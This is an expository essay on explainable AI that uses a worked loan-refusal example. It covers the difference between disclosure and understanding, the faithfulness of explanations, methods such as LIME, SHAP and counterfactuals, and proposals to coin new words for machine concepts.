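# Building AI Whose Reasoning Non-Specialists Can Understand, and the Limits of Disclosure

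## What it means to make a model's reasoning understandable, and to whom

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the workings of AI models understandable to people. Most current models learn from data and compute their outputs by arithmetic on numbers that don't correspond to familiar concepts. An engineer can print out every one of those numbers and still be unable to say why the model gave one answer rather than another. A patient, loan applicant, judge or regulator can do even less with the printout, although they may have to act on the answer or live with it. To address this, some researchers build models that compute with quantities people recognise, while others translate an ordinary model's operations into terms people understand afterwards.

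### How a trained model turns an input into an output

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She has missed one payment in the past year and has been in her current job for six months. The lender's automated score for her does not meet the cutoff, and the lender turns her down.

Engineers call the facts that go into such a model its input features. Real credit models use many, but this example uses only two, the number of missed payments and the years in the present job. She has missed one payment and has been in her job for half a year. Suppose first that the lender uses a simple scorecard. Everyone starts with 600 points, loses 80 for each missed payment and gains 60 for each year in the job, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 580. She gets 600 − 80 + 30 = 550, so she is refused. The 80 and the 60 are called weights, and they set how much each feature counts. Anyone who can do basic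 arithmetic can follow this and see that she would have got the loan with no missed payment (630 points) or with a full year in the job (580 points).

Now suppose the lender uses a neural network, though a tiny one. Between the inputs and the output sits a layer of two units, called neurons, and each computes an intermediate number, called an activation. Write *m* for missed payments and *j* for years in the job:

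- first activation = 2*m* − *j*, or zero if that is negative
- second activation = *m* + *j* − 1, or zero if that is negative
- risk score = 0.6 × the first activation − 0.1 × the second

For her, the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, which give a risk score of 0.85. The lender refuses anyone above 0.5, so the network leads to the same refusal as the scorecard. Both would have approved her with no missed payment or with a full year in the job. But the network's second activation rises with both missed payments and time in the job, and banking has no word for that combination.

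In a real network, the weights are learned through training rather than chosen by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons when the model makes mistakes. In an image model, the first layers might come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine them into faces or objects. Researchers also call these patterns features, though the model learns them during training, unlike the input features a lender types in.

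A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of calculation, which produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Anthropic, which trains the language model Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model performs billions of computations for every word it produces, and that the strategies encoded in those computations "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

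A model's intermediate numbers lack labels because training doesn't require them to stand for anything a person would recognise. Training compares the model's output with the desired output and changes the weights to bring the two closer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the concepts a network computes with "need not be aligned to individual neurons".

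Numbers without labels can still carry meaning, but someone has to find it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an open language model that promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron activates did not mention John.

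Researchers dispute how far such searches can get. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with measurements on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if most single neurons are readable, a reader may have to examine a great many of them for each word of output.

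### Disclosure, transparency, explanation and understanding

The field has no settled vocabulary. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the relation, and many use the two words interchangeably. Other distinctions are more useful to people outside the field.

Disclosure means making information about a system available, whether or not anyone can use it. Transparency means that a given person can find out what they need to know about how the system works. An explanation is an account, addressed to someone, of why the system gave an output. Understanding is the recipient's ability to predict, check, challenge or reuse what the system does.

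The loan applicant could have each of these without the next. If the lender publishes every weight of a large network, it has disclosed the model, but she still has no way to find out what counted against her. If it instead uses the scorecard, posts the points table on its website and gives her a copy of her file, she can find out, so the system is transparent to her. But if her letter contains only the word "declined", nobody has explained the decision to her. If the lender writes that it refused her for "adverse repayment conduct and insufficient tenure", it has given her a true explanation, but she may well not realise that this refers to one missed payment and six months in a job, or that another six months would have been enough.

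She could also understand a good deal with very little disclosure. The lender might keep its model secret and tell her in plain words about the payment and the six months. She would know enough to wait and reapply, or to dispute the payment if she had in fact made it, but she could not check that the lender had told her the truth.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an explanation, which is the information a system provides, from an interpretation, which is the understanding someone gains from it. Zhong therefore calls whether the recipient understands "an empirical question". Researchers can settle it only by testing people, not by inspecting the explanation.

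### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The scorecard is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read the quantities it computes with. Developers choose interpretability by design when they pick the learning algorithm, as *Methods Overview*, an online textbook chapter, points out. More elaborate designs include the concept bottleneck, which forces every prediction through a layer of named concepts.

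A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to provide one. Some post-hoc methods examine what the network has learned internally. Others use only its inputs and outputs. For example, an analyst could change the applicant's inputs one at a time, rerun the network, and report that a full year in the job would have reversed the result. The analyst wouldn't need to know what the second activation represents, or that it exists.

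Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the role of this woman's missed payment in this refusal. A whole-model, or global, explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as the scorecard's rule that one missed payment lowers the score by as much as sixteen months in a job raises it. The applicant mostly wants a local explanation. Somebody who suspects that the lender disadvantages young people, who tend to have shorter job histories, needs a global one, because no single refusal would reveal the pattern. Anyone can apply the scorecard's general rule to a single case by putting in the numbers. With a large network, an analyst may be able to explain one decision reasonably well but say very little about the rest.

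Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. If the lender had told the applicant that her income was too low, she would probably have believed it, since low income is a common reason to refuse a loan. But neither model takes income as an input, so the explanation would be plausible but completely unfaithful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that several widely used methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. It compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict emotion. The problem does not make every result from the AI methods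 false, but it does mean that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a real mechanism.

Faithfulness alone doesn't help the applicant either, since a complete list of the model's weights is perfectly faithful but the applicant couldn't understand it. Some language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Anyone can read these steps, but they may not match the model's underlying computation.

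### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three reasons people cannot see how an algorithm classified or ranked them. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, because most people have no training in reading code or statistics. The third is the form and scale of the computation in machine learning itself.

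Disclosure can remove the lender's secrecy. It does not train the applicant to read the material, but it lets a consumer group or an expert witness read it for her. Disclosure does nothing about the difficulty caused by the scale and form of the computation. Developers of large models have always had full access to their own weights, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still concludes that "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood". Progress on that difficulty requires building the model differently or finding a way to translate its computation.

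There are also arguments for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. Tomsett and colleagues mention a worry closer to the loan case, that applicants who understand a score too well could game it. How serious this worry is depends on what applicants would do with the knowledge. For example, staying in a job for another six months to raise a score looks like gaming only if job tenure was already a poor measure of reliability.

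### Who wants to understand, and for what

Understanding is an ability, so it depends on what a person is trying to do. Tomsett and colleagues sort the people around a system into six roles: those who create it, those who operate it, those who make decisions based on its output, those affected by the decisions, those whose data was used to train it, and those who examine it afterwards. One person can hold several roles. A judge who consults a risk score before granting bail both operates the system and makes the decision, and if the defendant appeals, the defence lawyers become examiners. Most questions about non-specialists concern five audiences.

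| Audience | What they want to do | What they have to be able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Debug and improve the model | Which part of the computation produces an error |
| Doctor | Decide whether to rely on an output | Whether the output fits this patient |
| Refused applicant | Challenge the decision, or get a different one next time | Which facts counted, whether they are correct, and what would have changed the result |
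| Regulator | Audit the system against rules | How it treats whole groups of people, and whether the documentation is accurate |
| Citizen | Judge whether its use is legitimate | Who uses it, for what purpose, and who answers for mistakes |

In practice, transparency work serves engineers first. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, drew on surveys and interviews with 59 people who build AI systems. They focused much more on accuracy and debugging than on helping affected people understand decisions. The sample is small, and only 19 people completed the whole survey. But all of them had experience with transparency work, so builders in general probably do even less to help outsiders understand.

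An explanation made for one audience can leave out another. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives the example of an alert that warns a clinician about a high-risk patient. Because the clinician has to respond quickly, it seems natural to design the explanation for the clinician, but the patient may then get little or no explanation. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians typically need to inspect how much each input contributed, while patients need an accessible account that does not alarm them. Because these needs differ, rewording the clinician's explanation for the patient is not trivial.

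Unlike the professionals, the refused applicant has a personal stake in the decision. She wants grounds for reversing it, and in some places the law entitles her to reasons. A citizen judging the whole scheme might need more than a perfect explanation of each decision. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky give the example of a health insurer that offers a better rate to a customer with an extremely healthy lifestyle. That customer has nothing to complain about, but premiums rise for people who cannot afford to live that way. To judge such a scheme, people need to know its purpose and who is responsible for it, which is partly why Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat explainability as only one part of transparency.

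Any such list of audiences is rough. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role labels conflate what people know with what they need, and that a scale from novice to expert ignores lived experience. The loan applicant cannot read code, but she may know that the payment went missing because her bank botched a transfer, which an engineer could not learn from the model's weights.

What people know also depends on the groups they belong to. An epistemic community is a group that shares concepts, methods and standards of proof, such as radiologists, judges or benefit claimants. Earlier writers had used the term in various ways, most often for scientific communities. Peter Haas (1992) gave it a narrower definition for the study of international relations in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and policy. He reserved it for networks of professionals with recognised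 expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members had to share values, beliefs about causes, criteria for valid knowledge and a policy enterprise. Benefit claimants would not qualify, however much they know about how an agency treats people, because they have no recognised professional standing.

Under the wider definition, as under Haas's, a community has its own criteria for what counts as knowledge, and these affect what it needs from an explanation. Suppose the lender states that a missed payment raised the applicant's risk score. A statistician will want to know whether missed payments predict default in the lender's data. A judge will want to know whether the record is accurate and whether the lender was entitled to use it. Other applicants who were refused may want to compare their letters to see whether everyone who recently changed jobs was refused.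 An explanation that completely satisfies the statistician could still be almost useless to the judge.

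## What translating a computation into a concept involves

Translating a computation means restating part of it in concepts a person already uses. The translator has to choose a level of description, pick out a variable, name it, check that the name fits, and tailor the account to the recipient's question. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied these steps mostly through argument and worked examples. These methods can show exactly what an explanation claims and how the claim could be false, but not how often real explanations are false or whether recipients notice.

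### From an activation to a stated reason

Suppose the lender replaces its two-neuron network with one that has a thousand neurons in its last layer. For the woman who applied for the loan, neuron 412 has an activation of 0.8. The network multiplies this by a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.40, and adds the contributions of the other 999 neurons, which total 0.22. Her risk score is 0.62 and the cutoff is still 0.5, so the lender refuses her.

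An analyst at the lender has to turn this calculation into something a clerk can tell the applicant. He could describe the whole calculation, the behaviour of single units, or only how applications relate to decisions. A description of the whole calculation would leave nothing out, but nobody could read it. He chooses single units, which leaves out the many earlier steps that produced the 0.8. He also assumes it makes sense to talk about one unit.

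Suppose someone explains a loan refusal by pointing to unit 412, because it contributes most to the score. Setting the unit's activation to zero lowers the score to 0.22, and the applicant would have got the loan. But the unit's contribution of 0.40 would not have reached the cutoff for refusal on its own. "Unit 412 caused the refusal" is therefore true only given what the other units added, and an explanation that mentions only unit 412 omits this condition.

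To find a name, he looks up the 200 past applicants with the highest activations on the unit. Of these, 160 had missed a payment, so he writes "missed payments". The name leaves out the other 40, who had missed no payments but had recently changed banks. Somebody then changes the label to "unreliable payer" for the clerk's screen. This turns an event into a character trait, which people expect to last and blame the person for, though nothing in the network corresponds to such a trait.

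The applicant had in fact done both. She changed banks in the spring, and the payment went missing when the bank botched the transfer. The analyst checks the name by rerunning the network on altered versions of her application. If the other units' contributions stay the same, he might get these results:

| Application | Activation of unit 412 | Risk score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.8 | 0.62 | Refused |
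| Without the missed payment | 0.3 | 0.37 | Approved |
| Without the change of bank | 0.5 | 0.47 | Approved |

Either change would have reversed the decision. Calling her an "unreliable payer" therefore hides a fact that changed the outcome and has nothing to do with whether she pays her debts.

A judge can't check "unreliable payer" against any record. "The applicant missed one payment in the past year" is checkable, but giving it as the only reason conceals the change of bank. The lender might instead tell the court that it refused her because her file showed a missed payment and a change of bank, and that it would have approved her if either had been absent. This statement leaves out the activation, the unit and nearly everything else about the network, but the court can hold the lender to it. It also raises the question of whether a lender should count a change of bank against anyone,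 which the network's weight for that factor doesn't settle.

### Levels of description

Philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

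Creel argues that each can exist without the others. An engineer can trace how every neuron in a small neural network responds to a new image and predict the classification, yet still not know what rule the network has learned. This counts against the philosopher Paul Humphreys's earlier proposal that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. Checking a long program this way could take more than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not understand how the steps combine. Knowing the algorithm and the code also does not reveal what went wrong in a single run. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, which is very hard to detect by reading the program.

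In the loan case, functional transparency would include the rule that missed payments and changes of bank raise the score. Structural transparency would cover unit 412 and its weight. Run transparency would cover the file the lender entered that day and how the missed payment got into it. The applicant's best ground for a challenge, the botched transfer, is in the data for her run, so even a perfect account of the algorithm would not include it.

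Partial transparency can be enough for a task. LIME, a widely used post-hoc explanation method, makes slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a model that diagnoses illnesses, LIME might give "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for diagnosing flu. The model never computed with such a list, but Creel counts the list as functional transparency about that one diagnosis and thinks it would be more useful to a doctor than a trace of the model's actual steps.

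Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "transparency" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of a person trying to know about it. Creel's three kinds of transparency are kinds of knowledge, but the knower is always an expert, because Creel deliberately sets aside secrecy and lack of training. The scheme classifies what there is to know about the lender's network but doesn't address whether the applicant could understand any of it.

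### Whether the variable matters and whether the name fits

The analyst claimed that unit 412 raised the applicant's score and that it stood for missed payments. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of claim. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable. It defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with an ordinary-language description of what the variable represents. An explanation has causal faithfulness if it is right about what the variable does, and semantic faithfulness if the description is right about what the variable represents.

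They set three conditions for causal faithfulness. One is that the variable must be part of the computation that produces the output. This rules out much of the evidence from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. A probe might recover applicants' ages from the lender's network with perfect accuracy even if the network didn't use age.

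The explanation must also predict what happens when someone intervenes. If Δ̂ is the change in the output that the explanation predicts and Δ is the change that the intervention produces, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that the user is willing to accept. Setting unit 412 to zero should lower the score by 0.40, and it does so exactly, because the last layer only adds up contributions. For a unit deeper in the network, whose effect passes through further layers, the prediction could be well off.

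The remaining causal condition is that training prepared the model for the intervention. If unit 412 never falls below 0.1 for any real applicant, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that training didn't cover, and the result may reveal little about how the network treats real people. Madsen and colleagues therefore keep such edits within the variable's normal range.

To be semantically faithful, an explanation must be accurate, name variables that together account for enough of the output, and give the remainder. Unit 412 accounts for about 65% of the applicant's score, so an honest explanation would include the fact that roughly a third came from elsewhere.

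An explanation can pass the causal tests and still fail the semantic ones. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Changing the variable has exactly the predicted effect, but the label is incomplete. Researchers call this concept leakage. The label "missed payments" has the same fault, since the unit also carries information about changes of bank.

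The two kinds of faithfulness need different tests. An engineer can check causal faithfulness by changing a number and comparing results. Somebody checking the name has to decide which cases to look at and whether they belong together, and another 200 applicants might have revealed yet another group. Madsen and colleagues require that a domain expert with enough context can recognise whether a concept is present. But an expert's concept, such as "insufficient tenure" in a refusal letter, may mean nothing to the person affected.

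### Which "why" the person is asking

An account can be faithful in both senses and still answer the wrong question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another they had expected or hoped for, though they often leave the alternative unspoken. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. Miller also found that people select one or two causes from many and don't want a complete list.

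The right answer depends on the foil. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the missed payment and the change of bank are both good answers. Suppose her sister got the loan with an application that differed only in that she had kept her old bank. The sister had missed a payment too, so if the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her sister, only the change of bank answers the question. If she asks why it refused her rather than offering a smaller loan, the answer may lie in the lender's policy rather than in the network. A clerk who reads out the same three factors in response to each of these questions won't reliably answer all of them.

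Most of the research Miller reviewed was about how people explain things to one another, and it doesn't show that contrastive explanations of AI models improve anyone's decisions. But it does give a principled way to simplify explanations. Two cases usually differ in only a small share of their causes, so a contrastive explanation can be short without being false.

### Whether a simplified explanation can give understanding

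Many post-hoc explanations are short because they replace the model with a simpler one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the same as the original, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin recommends using models that people can read instead.

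An explanation may also match a model's predictions while citing factors that the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model, with race as one factor, to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that used only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

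The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that these explanations compute something different from the original model and sometimes give different outputs, but he argues that this does not prevent understanding. Scientists routinely learn from idealisations, models that deliberately misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they did not attract one another. Evolutionary biologists have explained why vampire bats share blood with a model in which the population is infinite and bats reproduce asexually. The model still captures a real pattern, which is that reciprocal sharing pays off in the long run.

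Fleisher says good idealisations have three benefits and argues that LIME can have all of them. An idealisation makes a system simple enough to grasp. It sets some factors to an obviously false value, often zero, to signal that they make no important difference. It also removes other factors, including some that do matter, so the user can concentrate on one pattern of cause and effect.

A loan applicant is less likely than a physicist to recognise a zero as a simplification. The physicist knows that molecules attract one another, so a zero for that attraction is not misleading. An applicant who sees a zero beside "time in job" on a chart has no such background and may conclude that her time in the job never matters. LIME considers only small changes to her application, so several more years in the job might well have changed the result.

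Fleisher and Rudin disagree less than it first appears. On Fleisher's account, an explanation has to show what would change if a factor changed. If COMPAS takes no account of race, changing only a defendant's recorded race would change nothing, so Fleisher has as much reason as Rudin to reject an explanation that cites race. Rudin's argument from perfect fidelity applies to stand-in models, not to every statement about a decision. "The lender would have approved you without the missed payment" doesn't reproduce the network, but rerunning the network without the missed payment can show that the statement is exactly true. Fleisher and Rudin still disagree about approximations that identify the right factors but get some cases wrong. A researcher who studies thousands of decisions can learn a lot from an approximation that is right 90% of the time, but it doesn't help an applicant whose decision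 is among the other 10%. Fleisher also concedes that different methods often identify different factors for the same decision, and that people can manipulate some of the methods.

Even good scientific models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't distinguish harmful simplifications from helpful ones. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. But *SIDEs* also describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution whose simplifications attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways, and later had to be removed. On a small scale, the label "missed payments" similarly shifts responsibility for the refusal from a change of bank to the applicant's conduct.

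In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists use an opaque model to understand something in the world, such as a disease, the main obstacle is a lack of evidence linking the model to that phenomenon. A network that classifies skin cancers from photographs can help doctors understand the disease, even though the network is opaque, because medical research already connects the look of a mole with cancer. Sullivan is disputing a common view, which *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out, that a model can provide understanding only if people understand the model itself. Critics reply that her argument works only for a weak notion of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon requires more insight into the network.

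Sullivan's argument applies more to the lender than to the applicant. Good evidence that people who change banks default more often would help the lender understand why the network's predictions succeed, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that the network had counted her change of bank. For her to understand the decision, somebody has to find out what the model used. Sullivan also thinks the inside of a model matters, and argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when mistakes would do more harm, users need both stronger outside evidence for the model and more transparency about it.

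### How groups cooperate without sharing concepts

The analyst, the clerk, the applicant and the judge may never mean the same thing by "missed payment", but sociologists and historians of science have found that groups can work together even when they understand a term differently.

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Trappers wanted payment for their animals, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution. They cooperated through things such as specimens, maps and standard forms for recording where and when a collector had caught an animal. A trapper could fill in the form correctly without holding any view about evolution. Star and Griesemer call these shared things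 boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

The analyst, the applicant and a judge could all point to the same line in the payment record and discuss it, even though it means something different to each of them. To the analyst it is an input, to the applicant it is the week her bank botched a transfer, and to the judge it is an entry that may be accurate or inaccurate. "Unit 412" can't serve as a shared reference because only the analyst can find it, and "unreliable payer" can't because it doesn't refer to anything the applicant could look up and correct.

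In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison describes a closer kind of cooperation, which he calls a trading zone. His cases include the theoretical physicists and engineers who developed radar in the Second World War. They had different aims and different standards for a good explanation, but they worked side by side and gradually built a limited common language for the problems they shared. Galison compares it to a pidgin, the simplified language that develops when peoples who trade have no language in common. A shared language of this kind sometimes grows into a full one, as a pidgin can grow into a creole.

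A trading zone requires repeated contact and a way for each side to tell the other that it has misunderstood. An applicant who receives one letter has neither, so a well-designed standard form is a more realistic model for that case. A consumer organisation that handles hundreds of refusals or a specialist tribunal might have both. Star, Griesemer and Galison studied cases in which cooperation largely succeeded, so their work shows that groups can cooperate without agreeing on concepts, but not how often such cooperation succeeds.

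### New words for machine concepts

These accounts all concern human groups, which share a world and most of a language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the gap between people and machines is wider. They describe human and machine concepts as partly overlapping sets, and expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection. One of their examples is the program AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and human players may have had no concept for the pattern behind it. Hewitt and his colleagues also cite a study in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the program AlphaZero, as evidence that people can learn machine concepts.

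Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want machines to follow. A good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and speakers can combine it with other words. A new word also helps keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches the human one. When researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word "sentiment" to show that it names the machine's version, which probably doesn't match human sentiment exactly.

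To try this out, they added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model from Google. They trained the list of numbers that stands for the new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example paired a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and training adjusted the new word's numbers to make the better response more likely.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. On the test instructions, the model never met the length limits with "ensure" but met them much more often with the new word.

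The researchers used another new word to ask for variety. They had the model, Gemma, guess a whole number from 1 to 9, one of which was correct. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its expected chance of success was about 20% even after 100 tries. With the word, its guesses were far more varied and that chance rose substantially.

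Both experiments show that a trained word can control a model, but they don't show that people lacked a word for what they wanted. The model failed to follow "at least 600 words" and "give me a different answer" even though both instructions are clear in English. The new words fixed the model's behaviour without teaching people anything about its concepts.

In a further experiment, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word for "good" on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, the model wrote one in effusive language. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Across 50 responses of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" and 3.2 for "extremely not good". The gap is modest, and Gemma had also supplied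 the scores used in training. More importantly, the researchers learned what the word meant by reading the responses and describing them in ordinary English, noting, for example, that refusals often got the lowest scores.

They concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept at length. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome, and that nobody could talk easily about houses without the word "house". This is a good reason to coin words for things people discuss often, but it is a weaker claim than the one in their title. They also acknowledge that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They judge a word by whether people can do something useful with it, which tests its effect on the model much more than whether anyone has described it correctly.

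*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more limited test for a new term, which is whether it captures an important distinction that existing concepts don't. A term for unit 412's pattern might pass this test for the lender's analysts, who could call the pattern "412-type" to remind themselves not to read it as unreliability. The applicant would gain nothing from the new term, because the familiar words "a missed payment or a recent change of bank" already give her the information she needs.

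### Technical terms that borrow everyday meanings

AI researchers have mostly used familiar words for unfamiliar operations, the opposite of what Hewitt and colleagues recommend. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call one form of this "glosslighting". A speaker uses a word with a narrow technical definition, the audience hears its richer everyday meaning, and the speaker can cite the technical definition if anyone objects. In their view, this need not be deliberate, as long as the misunderstanding was foreseeable and the speaker could have chosen another word.

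One example from LaCroix and colleagues is "attention", which they describe literally as "weighted similarity operations". In a language model, this operation compares the numbers for one token with those for others and uses the results to set how much of each to mix in. A doctor who reads that a model "attended to" part of a scan may assume that the model examined that part and found it relevant to the diagnosis. Rudin uses a photograph of a dog to show why this would be a mistake. The attention map of the evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

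"Inference" has a similar problem. For engineers it means running a trained model on an input to get an output. A bank clerk who hears that the model "inferred" that an applicant was a bad risk may imagine that it weighed the evidence and drew a conclusion. Yet *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) recommends "inference" as a replacement for "reasoning", on the grounds that it is well defined and free of psychological overtones. The word can be neutral for statisticians and still mislead the clerk.

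In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a meaningless label such as G0034 instead, and see whether they could convince anyone that the code implemented some part of understanding. LaCroix and colleagues revive this advice for public communication, though they accept that metaphors can be useful among experts who know the metaphors' limits. For example, the vocabulary of reward and learning helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do.

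Plain mechanical language can mislead too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors: taking fluent text as proof of a humanlike mind, and taking next-token prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many strong objections to humanlike language rest on misconceptions about both people and machines.

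The literal translations that LaCroix and colleagues offer also need checking. Their glossary defines a hallucination, a model's false or invented output, as divergence from the training distribution, meaning that the output does not resemble the training data. But they explain elsewhere that a model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence given that same distribution. Readers believe an invented citation because it can look exactly like the real ones in the training data. The glossary's definition sounds more technical than "hallucination", but for invented citations it is semantically unfaithful in the same way as "unreliable payer".

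## What mathematics shows about explanations of single decisions

The explanation "The lender would have approved you without the missed payment" can be exactly true even if nobody understands how the lender's neural network works. But the applicant who hears it will probably conclude more, for instance that she will get the loan if she reapplies next year with no missed payments, a slightly higher salary and a slightly larger overdraft. Mathematicians can prove whether such conclusions follow from an explanation. A proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show how many real models meet them.

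### Four ways to explain a decision

A gradient lists how fast the score changes with a tiny change in each input. The two-neuron network from the loan example gave a risk score of 0.85 to the applicant, who had one missed payment and half a year in her job. At that point the gradient is 1.1 for missed payments and −0.7 for years in the job. Another half year should therefore lower the score by 0.35, to 0.50, and the network does return 0.50. Removing the missed payment should lower it by 1.1, to −0.25, but the network returns 0 because both activations have reached zero by then. The gradient gives the slope only at her current inputs, so it can be wrong about larger changes.

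SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory, divides the gap between a person's score and the average score among her features. Let v(J, x) be the average score when the features in the set J have her values and all other features take random values from the population. The share of feature *j* is

Φⱼ(x) = Σ ( |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(J ∪ {j}, x) − v(J, x) )

where *d* is the number of features, |J| is the number of features in J, and the sum runs over every set J that leaves out *j*. In other words, SHAP reveals her features one at a time, records how much the average score moves when *j* appears, and averages this over every possible order.

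An anchor explains a decision about an applicant by giving a rule that covers them and nearly always leads to the same decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, derived an anchor from a small decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes/no questions. They trained the tree on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The rule was that applicants with certain kinds of checking account and a loan term of 32 months or more were bad risks. The tree classified all 83 training applicants who fitted the rule as bad risks, so the anchor had a precision of 100% on them. But the applicant whose refusal it explained was a good risk according to the dataset.

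A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call a counterfactual strong if no smaller change would have changed the decision, and weak if there is no such guarantee. Applicants get weak counterfactuals, because practical software looks for a similar file with a different result and isn't guaranteed to find the most similar one.

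### What an explanation rules out

Earlier researchers found that these methods often contradict one another about the same decision, depend on their settings, and let a dishonest provider manipulate the result. In a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues argue that better methods would not solve the problem, because any local explanation of a complex model leaves too much about the model undetermined.

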